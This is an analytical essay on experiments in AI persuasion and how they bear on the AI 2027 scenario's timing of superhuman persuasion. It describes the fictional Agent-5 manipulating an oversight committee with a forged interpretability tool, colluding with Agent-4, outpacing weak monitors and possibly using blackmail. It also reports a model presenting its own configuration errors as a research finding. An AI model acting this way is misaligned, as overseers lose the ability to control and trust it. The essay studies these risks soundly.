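Size matters even less for single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns to model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), describes 720 messages written by 24 models on 10 American political issues and shown to 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size adds little once a model does both reliably.

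Size still helps in conversation, perhaps because the model has more to do there, such as answering objections. In the *Science* study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, imitation, they trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

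The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3.

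Choosing among replies helps only if some are better than others. Suppose the quality of a model's replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with their true quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 12 replies then improves the average reply by about

$$1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Choosing from 20 replies raises the 1.63 only to 1.87. A model that writes much the same reply every time has a small $\sigma$ and gains little. The researchers suggest this is one reason the method added only 0.6 points, on average, to the models that companies had already post-trained.

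In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that using a reward model to choose among replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model that gained the most attention, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much computing power. On the trend for open models, 50 times the computing power adds 3.1 points, so choosing among replies helped about as much as that increase would. A small model evidently writes some good replies already, and the main improvement comes from selecting them.

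Hackenburg told the University of Oxford that fine-tuning can make a tiny open model as persuasive as the largest commercial ones, which slightly overstates the small model's own contribution. The reward model that scored every reply was a version of GPT-4o, and imitation, the method that changed the open models themselves, barely helped.

Imitation did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), in which 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 73%. Training it further to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones made no measurable difference, though this stage reused the same data.

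I give this result less weight. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and their comparison model had been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have made it easy to beat. GPT-4 also did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the effects of single messages in the *Science* study.

### Prompts, personal details and facts

A company can also make a model more persuasive just by giving it better instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Asking for facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. Two techniques that campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

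Giving some models the participant's age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. That counts against the idea that a chatbot gains much by tailoring its arguments. It is weaker evidence about AI companions, which might have talked with a user for years and earned their trust.

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Across prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts prompt and fewer than 10 without it.

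*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Normally the models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words and delayed their replies by about a minute and a half, the number of claims fell from 37 to 12 per conversation and the persuasive effect shrank by 4.2 points. The slower pace may also have given people more time to think of counterarguments, so having fewer claims might not explain the whole drop. Either way, a good general model can write quickly and know a lot without any persuasion training.

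### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, most claims were accurate, but the more persuasive setups tended to produce less accurate ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts prompt, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

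Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal details. It would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup, but 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests that the false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

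In the 2026 experiments, most participants didn't notice the false claims. Those who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

### Differences between leading models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) concluded that gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They based this conclusion mainly on the finding that the new models beat campaign advertisements, which an older model had not done in a similar experiment.

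Their experiments don't separate general ability from training, though, and general ability did not predict which of the new models would do best. Grok 4 was probably the strongest reasoner of the four models in the August experiment. When xAI released it in July 2025, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3. But in the experiment it came last on immigration and third on the minimum wage, while Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both.

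Claude also led in November, when the researchers tested newer models. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. The gap between Claude and Grok is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently the most persuasive of the models they tested. Post-training could explain this pattern, but so could model size, which the companies keep secret.

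The facts prompt also worked less reliably than in the *Science* study. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 percentage points to 20.3, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. That drop is bigger than the gap between the best and worst models in the experiment, so a model's measured persuasiveness can depend heavily on a single instruction. Without the facts prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take a concrete action, such as calling their state representative, and conversations with more of these appeals had larger effects. The appeals may not have caused those larger effects, because a model may save them for people who already seem convinced.

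### What this means for the date

If targeted training matters, the date of superhuman persuasion depends partly on whether someone decides to train a model to persuade. The data is cheap. The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each, which comes to about £100,000 at £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments. OpenBrain, which spends $4 billion a year on recordings of people doing long tasks, could easily afford persuasion training long before November 2027, and so could a political party.

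This makes Altman's order more plausible, since one interested company could bring persuasion forward without making its model better at anything else. But for leading models, the gain from the targeted training tested so far is small. An extra 0.63 points is worth about

$$10^{0.63/1.59} \approx 2.5$$

times the computing power on the overall trend, which would probably bring superhuman persuasion forward by much less than the years that separate some forecasts. The method was fairly crude, however. It only chose among replies to the same prompt, and the persuading model never learned from the scores. A company that used the reward model to train the persuader itself might get considerably more.

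The two versions of GPT-4o also suggest that superhuman persuasion could arrive early by accident. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a gain more than five times what the reward model added to leading models. If ordinary post-training can produce a gain that large, OpenBrain's decision to concentrate on AI research would not necessarily delay superhuman persuasion until Agent-5.

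### Short conversations and long campaigns

All these experiments measure the effect of one message or one short conversation. Agent-5 has to keep persuading a committee for weeks, which means remembering what it told each member, predicting how they will react to new evidence, and sometimes conceding an argument now to win a more important one later. General ability probably matters more for this than for a nine-minute chat.

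It is also harder to train. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that a reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the persuader's moves worked. They use a language model as a simulated listener and estimate its beliefs after every turn. This gives the persuader much more feedback, but only from a simulation. Working out which move mattered would be harder still over several months of office politics, with several listeners who also talk to one another.

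Models can be persuasive in short conversations without much of this planning. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* reports two experiments in which models out-persuaded humans, and suggests that rhetorical technique can be enough without explicit reasoning about what the other person thinks. Successful lobbying, however, requires knowing what each official wants.

More reasoning doesn't always make models better at reading people, either. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasive situations, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model's accuracy at recognising emotions from 41% to 49%. But it lowered a medium-sized version's accuracy at recognising intentions from 74% to 67%. The test doesn't involve persuading anyone, so it is weak evidence about strategy.

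A company could also train for the wrong result. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. A reward model trained on opinion surveys might therefore make a chatbot better at changing opinions without making it better at getting a committee to vote its way.

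## Have AI systems already passed expert human persuaders?

AI systems have already passed expert human persuaders in short text conversations with strangers. AI models beat champion debaters at changing opinions around the end of 2025, and by spring 2026 they were raising three times as much money as professional fundraisers. But a chatbot that argued covertly with its users for eight weeks barely changed their views. These experiments don't test the kind of persuasion in AI 2027, where Agent-5 spends weeks winning over a few powerful people. AI has not yet reached any of the scenario's four milestones, so this narrow kind of superhuman persuasion came before the superhuman coder.

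### The first comparisons

Early experiments mostly matched AI against ordinary people. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in short online debates if it knew a few personal details about the person it was debating, but not clearly better without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then beat people who were paid for success in a contest over quiz and forecasting questions. It was better at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers, which changed how much the quiz takers earned.

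*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was, on average, about as persuasive as humans. The results varied a lot, mainly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Because the average combines such different set-ups, it is weak evidence of how persuasive the best models could be in conversation by 2025, and we can't use it to compare them with experts.

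### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three measured opinion change much as the *Science* study had, using text conversations about British policy with a median length of 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

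The human persuaders included random members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could research their issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. Before the first experiment, each debater practiced for about an hour and a half with real participants.

In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters did better but were still 4.1 points behind AI.

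For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than AI did.

The debaters lost before the paper came out in June 2026. Half of the conversations in the first two experiments took place at least ten months before a follow-up survey in September 2026, so in about November 2025 or earlier.

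### How far ahead AI is

No individual human persuader did better than AI, and the humans differed little from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points among persuaders of the same type, and they detected no individual differences among the debaters.

These numbers allow a rough check against AI 2027's formal standard for superintelligence, under which an AI must be $k^2$ times as good as the best human if the best is $k$ times as good as the median. The average debater's effect was about 7.9 points. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the best of 56 debaters should be at about 9.5, so $k$ is about 1.2. The AI would then need

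$$1.2^2 \times 9.5 \approx 13.7$$

points, and it scored 13.9. On this one task, AI roughly meets the formal standard for being vastly better than humans. That sounds more dramatic than it is. The standard is easy to meet when the best human is hardly better than the median, and a lead of 6 points on a 100-point scale is a long way from convincing anyone of anything.

In Scott Alexander's comparison between charisma and running, bunching would be a sign of a limit. The human persuaders are bunched, and in a text chat the limit seems to be how fast a person can think and type, a limit that AI doesn't share.

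### Does it count if AI wins by typing faster?

When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human speed and message length, coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between the types of persuader, human and AI. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI. A typical claim from an AI seems to be about as persuasive as one from a debater, and the AI makes more of them.

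In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. AI's lead over the persuaders in those conversations was also 6.0 points.

An AI that wins by speed still counts as superhuman at this persuasion task, just as AI 2027 counts speed in its definition of a superhuman coder. But the advantage may not carry over to a spoken meeting. The human debaters averaged 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say about 240 words in that time, close to the AI's average of 294 per message. If AI is persuasive in text mostly because it writes more, a good human speaker should do much better against it out loud.

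The experiments didn't test this. Speech differs from text in other ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The chat software also slowed the humans down a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before their partner had replied.

### Raising real money

Changing a survey answer costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from Appco, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

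The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven ways the researchers thought a conversation might lead to a donation. The biggest gap was in getting people to make a concrete plan to give.

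This is good evidence that AI's advantage isn't limited to opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the stakes here were low. Participants could lose at most £1, while Appco's real donors had given the charity about £36 each on average.

A smaller experiment with more money at stake had a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they chose to give.

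The two results are compatible. The advisers in the second experiment were there to discuss the decision, whereas Claude had instructions to raise money. Participants also knew whether they were talking to an AI. With roughly 140 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points, although it would probably have detected one as large as Claude's.

### What is left after a few months

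In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

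This much fading is a bigger problem for a campaign that reaches each voter once than for an adviser who talks to the same official every day and can repeat the argument. It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and the researchers list this as a question for future work.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing repeated contact in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

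The covert chatbot changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, offer a useful way to think about the gap. People first have to receive a message and then have to accept it. If a share $r$ of the population receives it and those people's opinions move by $a$ points, average opinion moves by

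$$r \times a$$

If one voter in twenty agreed to an open conversation that moves people by 21 points, the whole electorate would move by only about 1 point. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measure $a$, the effect on people who have the conversation, and pay participants so that $r$, the share who agree to have it, equals one.

The same distinction probably explains why superhuman persuasion has been so hard to see outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it, we should notice the results, and says there is no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected AI to transform politics by now, but it is weaker evidence that AI lacks persuasive skill, because the best human canvassers also struggle to get people to listen.

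The covert experiment is also a poor model of Agent-5's position. A voter may go weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy to a chatbot. AI 2027's Oversight Committee exists to decide what to do about OpenBrain's AI, so the subject Agent-5 most needs to persuade its members about comes up at every meeting. They have asked for its evidence and can't easily ignore it. The experiment's result still counts against the idea that people gradually absorb a chatbot's views just by using it a lot.

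### What the experiments leave out

The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already trusts. They also didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who resemble the people Agent-5 outperforms more than debaters do.

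The experiments also don't test the longer planning that lobbying and office politics require. The persuader talks to one listener about one topic for 15 minutes, and never has to deal with the consequences of a false claim.

The listeners in the experiments also had little reason to be suspicious. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, made it at least 2 points less persuasive on each of the 60 policy issues tested. A simple label had little effect. People seem to resist persuasion better once they know what the AI is trying to do, which fits the slowdown ending, where researchers who already suspect Agent-4 see through its stories.

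The experiments also leave out one of Agent-5's advantages, a fake interpretability tool. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Much of Agent-5's success with the committee is manipulation in this sense, since it relies on the fake tool. An AI no better at conversation than today's models might do the same if it could forge evidence that nobody could check.

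### Persuasion, coding and research so far

The table shows the order in which AI reached several levels of ability outside the story.

| Date | What happened | Field |
|---|---|---|
| About November 2025 | AI beats champion debaters in text conversations | Persuasion |
| Spring 2026 | AI raises three times as much money as professional canvassers | Persuasion |
| September 2026 | AI agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematics |
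| October 2026 | The best models meet 65% of Epoch AI's standards for its own work | Research and office work |
| November 2026 | Newer models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees | Research and office work |
| Still to come | AI replaces the best human coders | Coding |

The mathematical results are the most impressive. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, carried a million-dollar prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours, although mathematicians disagree about who deserves credit for the method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems.

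But much of AI research involves decisions that a computer can't check the way it checks a proof, such as which experiment to run and what the results mean, and the models are weaker at these. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the work as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement.

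In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would notice the mistake before writing up the results.

The next round included newer models, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though, so the gap is closing quickly.

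Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to test whether progress on tasks that are easy to grade carries over to tasks that aren't. So far, AI is extremely good at persuading people in short conversations that end with a survey, just as it is at solving problems with checkable answers. In both cases, it is less impressive when the task is long and poorly defined. If that pattern holds, it would delay both Agent-5's kind of office politics and the superhuman AI researcher, for much the same reason.

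### Has AI reached any of the milestones?

The superhuman coder is the AI 2027 milestone closest to being reached. Testers at the AI newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) with GPT-6 Astra and called it one of the first fully capable AI engineers. However, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering ability, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

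Being a capable engineer is a much lower standard than being a superhuman coder. In August, the AI Futures Project still expected the Automated Coder, the easier milestone that replaced the superhuman coder, to be more than a year away. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo had by then somewhat reduced his estimate of how capable an Automated Coder needs to be, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

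The superhuman AI researcher is further off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, which is well short of the company's best researcher. Public models also don't meet Epoch AI's standard, which is lower than the milestone's because it requires only the work of a competent employee. Companies may have better unreleased models, but nothing published so far shows one at this level.

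The milestones that cover all cognitive work are even further away. The newer forecast's TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Progress is fast, since the best agent completed 2.5% when the test first came out, and more capable Claude models have followed. The test covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, not whole jobs, but 15.8% is still far below what TED-AI requires. The business professor Ethan Mollick is more generous in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), where he calls the model "almost" AGI, on a definition that leaves out dealing with other people.

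The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the project raised that estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. AI 2027 came out 20 months ago. At 65% to 90% of its pace, the real world would have covered 13 to 18 months of the story, which puts December 2026 between the story's May and October 2026. OpenBrain's best model at that point is Agent-1, whose only persuasive skill in the story is telling researchers what they want to hear.

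## How far do AI 2027 and Altman disagree, and what depends on it?

Altman and AI 2027 both expect AI to become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superhuman at everything, but they disagree about how long before. Altman expects it "well before", while in AI 2027's race ending the gap is about a month. The length of the gap matters less to the plot than the chapter title "Superhuman Politicking" suggests, because according to AI 2027, an AI with ordinary persuasive skill would have won anyway. It matters more to the people in the story, who could have used a longer gap to prepare.

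### Is a month "well before"?

By the calendar, hardly. Few people would describe a month that way.

The gap may be shorter still. Altman compared superhuman persuasion with AI that is "superhuman at general intelligence", and AI 2027's last milestone is stricter because it requires a large lead over the best humans. If Altman meant only a slight lead in every field, Agent-5 may have it in November, when it can quickly teach itself to beat top experts in fields its training didn't cover. Superhuman persuasion and general superhuman ability would then arrive in the same month.

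The gap looks much longer when measured in research progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 250, so the month contains about 21 years of progress at the human pace (250/12). This is a low estimate, because the multiplier keeps rising and reaches 2,000 by the time of superintelligence (ASI). The gap could also be nearly two months, from early November to late December, because the scenario dates events only by month. That is just long enough for the whole step from SIAR to ASI in the forecast, which takes 0.16 years and covers 95 years of human research.

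On the other hand, computing power doesn't speed up, so AI as a whole advances by only about

$$\frac{250 + 1}{2} \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 10 \text{ years}$$

in the month. Ten years ago, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist.

Someone who measured the gap in research progress rather than calendar time could say that even AI 2027 puts persuasion well before superintelligence. But Altman probably meant calendar time, because he was worried about strange outcomes for society, and those depend mostly on how much time passes.

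### Which clock matters for society?

Committees, courts and voters don't get faster when AI research does. In AI 2027, a month is enough time for the government to amend a contract, but probably not to vet a workforce or pass a serious law. In May 2027, the Defense Department gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance, and has to rush the applications through. In October, the government sets up the Oversight Committee within weeks by amending a contract it already has. Congress is slower, and in the slowdown ending it manages only a few payments to people who have lost their jobs.

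In AI 2027's race ending, December 2027 is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. If people start building a defence only when Agent-5 begins engaging in office politics, it has to work by the end of that month.

Agent-5 has far more time to prepare than they do. It works at about 100 times human speed in December, and the authors assume an average of 200 times for the following six months. If the committee met once a week, each copy of Agent-5 would have

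$$\frac{100}{52} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

of thinking time between meetings.

Faster research would help society if people could use it to build defences, such as an AI that warns officials when another AI is manipulating them. That would take an advanced AI they could trust, and in the race ending they don't have one. Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable model, so most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outclassed. As a result, Agent-5 gets nearly all the benefit of those 21 years. The slowdown ending is more hopeful in this respect because researchers can read the Safer models' reasoning and use those models to help with safety work.

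### Does the order of coding and persuasion matter?

Altman compared persuasion only with general intelligence. AI 2027 also puts persuasion after superhuman coding and superhuman AI research, which Altman's remark doesn't contradict. He would still be right if AI became superhuman at coding first, at persuasion a year later, and at everything several years after that.

Altman's prediction is harder to fit into AI 2027's timetable because only nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. If "well before" superintelligence means at least a year, superhuman persuasion has to arrive by December 2026, three months before the superhuman coder.

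A slower takeoff helps less than one might expect. In the race ending, persuasion arrives eight-ninths of the way through. If it kept that place in a takeoff of two years, which is Lifland's median, the gap would grow only to

$$24 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 2.7 \text{ months}$$

Superhuman persuasion would have to come by the halfway point to leave a gap of a year, so AI 2027's prediction and Altman's conflict unless persuasion moves earlier in AI 2027's sequence.

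### How persuasive does Agent-5 need to be?

AI 2027 leaves unlimited persuasion out of its plot partly because readers find it hard to believe, according to the scenario's "Superpersuasion" note. The note gives "Well, maybe!" as its answer to whether an AI could really make someone betray their country by typing at them.

A footnote supports the "maybe" with the AI Box experiment, a game associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and meant for people who are certain that no AI could talk them into releasing it. One player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer, and the other guards it. The guard loses only by conceding that they would have let the AI out. The authors find it amazing that any guard loses, since all they have to do is refuse. Guards have lost several games, including some without Yudkowsky's involvement, though the AI player has lost some of those too.

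This is weak evidence for unlimited persuasion. The guards volunteered, losing the game matters much less than a real escape would, and some guards held out. But ordinary people played the AI, so the game suggests that being certain you would never give in is a poor defence.

Agent-5 doesn't need to win this game in any case. AI 2027 says a misaligned AI would probably choose to stay in its data centre, because someone would eventually notice an escape. Agent-5 stays there, and the committee gives it more freedom because its work is so good.

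The rest of the note explains why ordinary persuasion is enough. Agent-5 has advantages as an adviser, and many important people already believe it is trustworthy, so it only has to keep producing arguments and evidence for that belief. These people also have other worries, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China. AI 2027 concludes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. It adds that the story probably underestimates superhuman persuasion, because the plot hardly uses it.

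Scott Alexander goes further on Astral Codex Ten. He considers the scenario "overdetermined", meaning it has more than enough causes to end the way it does, and thinks little would change if superhuman persuasion were impossible. In his view, persuasion mainly speeds things up. An AI can use it before it has robots or factories, for instance to win support for building them.

Lifland also called the outcome overdetermined when he spoke to Filan, but he was talking about a later stage, when misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them. He thinks they get there mostly because they are so capable, with perhaps "a bit of persuasion" as well. Countries that refuse to put AI in charge also risk defeat by countries that don't. This is plausible, but persuasive skill would make the most difference before everyone defers to the AIs, while people could still say no.

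### Would a typical lobbyist's skill be enough?

For the committee's decision in November, it probably would. The members want good news, and even a dull speaker could present Agent-5's fake interpretability tool successfully. Judging which evidence would alarm them is harder, and mistakes matter because the committee voted only 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If one member changed sides, the vote would be tied, and a second would create a majority for stopping. A typical lobbyist sometimes misjudges an audience, and Agent-5 might not survive a bad mistake.

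Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, mainly by being useful. AI 2027 compares losing access to it with losing both a laptop and a best friend. Usefulness could make Agent-5 as hard to give up as a laptop, but becoming an official's best friend would take charm that very few lobbyists have. If Agent-5 had only ordinary charm, officials might have consulted it all day but kept some distance, and they might have listened more carefully to the critics who said its advice served its own interests.

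Persuading the military takes even less charm. Arms companies' lobbyists warn about foreign threats all the time, and Agent-5 has a better record than they do, since AI 2027 suggests it could prove itself the country's best strategist in every war game. Its warning is also partly self-fulfilling, because the Chinese AI systems are using the same argument to arm China. If an official won't be persuaded, Agent-5 may resort to blackmail when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

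The comparison with a typical lobbyist is still a little misleading. Agent-5 is 400,000 copies that share a memory, so what one copy learns from a senator can shape what another offers a general a minute later. A lobbying firm with that much staff and coordination would be very powerful even if each lobbyist were mediocre.

Readers argued about this point in the comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a companion story that the AI Futures Project published in October 2025. In it, OpenBrain's CEO secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to him, and Agent-5 helps him rise to power. One reader doubted that subtle manipulation could improve his odds more than tenfold. Another replied that Agent-5 would only need to match the best human politicians, because a million robots that were merely good at fighting could probably defeat an army. The story's author tentatively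 agreed, as long as Agent-5 also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over them.

The first reader also pointed out that Agent-5 has to accomplish much less in AI 2027 than in the companion story. They thought that even if no AI manipulated anyone, there was more than a 10% chance that the race would continue despite China's concessions.

AI 2027's claim therefore holds up for the main events, but less well for their timing. A less persuasive Agent-5 would take longer to win people over. It could accept the delay because it prioritizes reliability far above speed, but its opponents would have more time to catch it.

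### What if a public model had the skill first?

Suppose superhuman persuasion arrives in July 2027 with Agent-3-mini, the cheap model that OpenBrain sells to the public, and AI development otherwise follows the scenario. The reasoning below draws on the scenario's details and is not a forecast. Public models can already persuade at a superhuman level in a narrow sense, since they beat expert persuaders in short text conversations, a result that Clark (2026) calls definitive in *Import AI 462*.

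Agent-3-mini is a less capable version of Agent-3. If it is superhuman at one-to-one conversation and campaigning, but not yet at office politics, the full model inside OpenBrain would presumably have those skills too, or could quickly learn them.

In the original story, the first superhuman persuader is an AI that is plotting against its makers. Agent-3 is also misaligned, but it doesn't plot, and apart from its dishonesty it mostly does what people tell it to. If Agent-3 were the first superhuman persuader instead, the skill would go to its users, including advertisers, charities, political campaigns and both sides of the argument about AI. A flattering model could also accidentally shift the opinions of millions of people, as Altman feared in the Conversations with Tyler interview.

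OpenBrain would have the most control, because Agent-3-mini runs on its servers and is very hard to trick into breaking its rules. But a rule against persuasion is harder to write than one against helping with bioweapons, because every sales pitch and job application involves persuasion. OpenBrain's lead might also be short, since its American competitors are about six months behind in July and China has had a stolen copy of Agent-2 since February.

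On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines two extremes. If an autocrat controls a superpersuasive AI, everyone ends up loving the autocrat. If nobody controls it, the result might resemble today's internet "on steroids", with sinister influencers gathering brainwashed followers. The July variation starts closer to the second, but OpenBrain could move it towards the first by keeping a more persuasive model for itself. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

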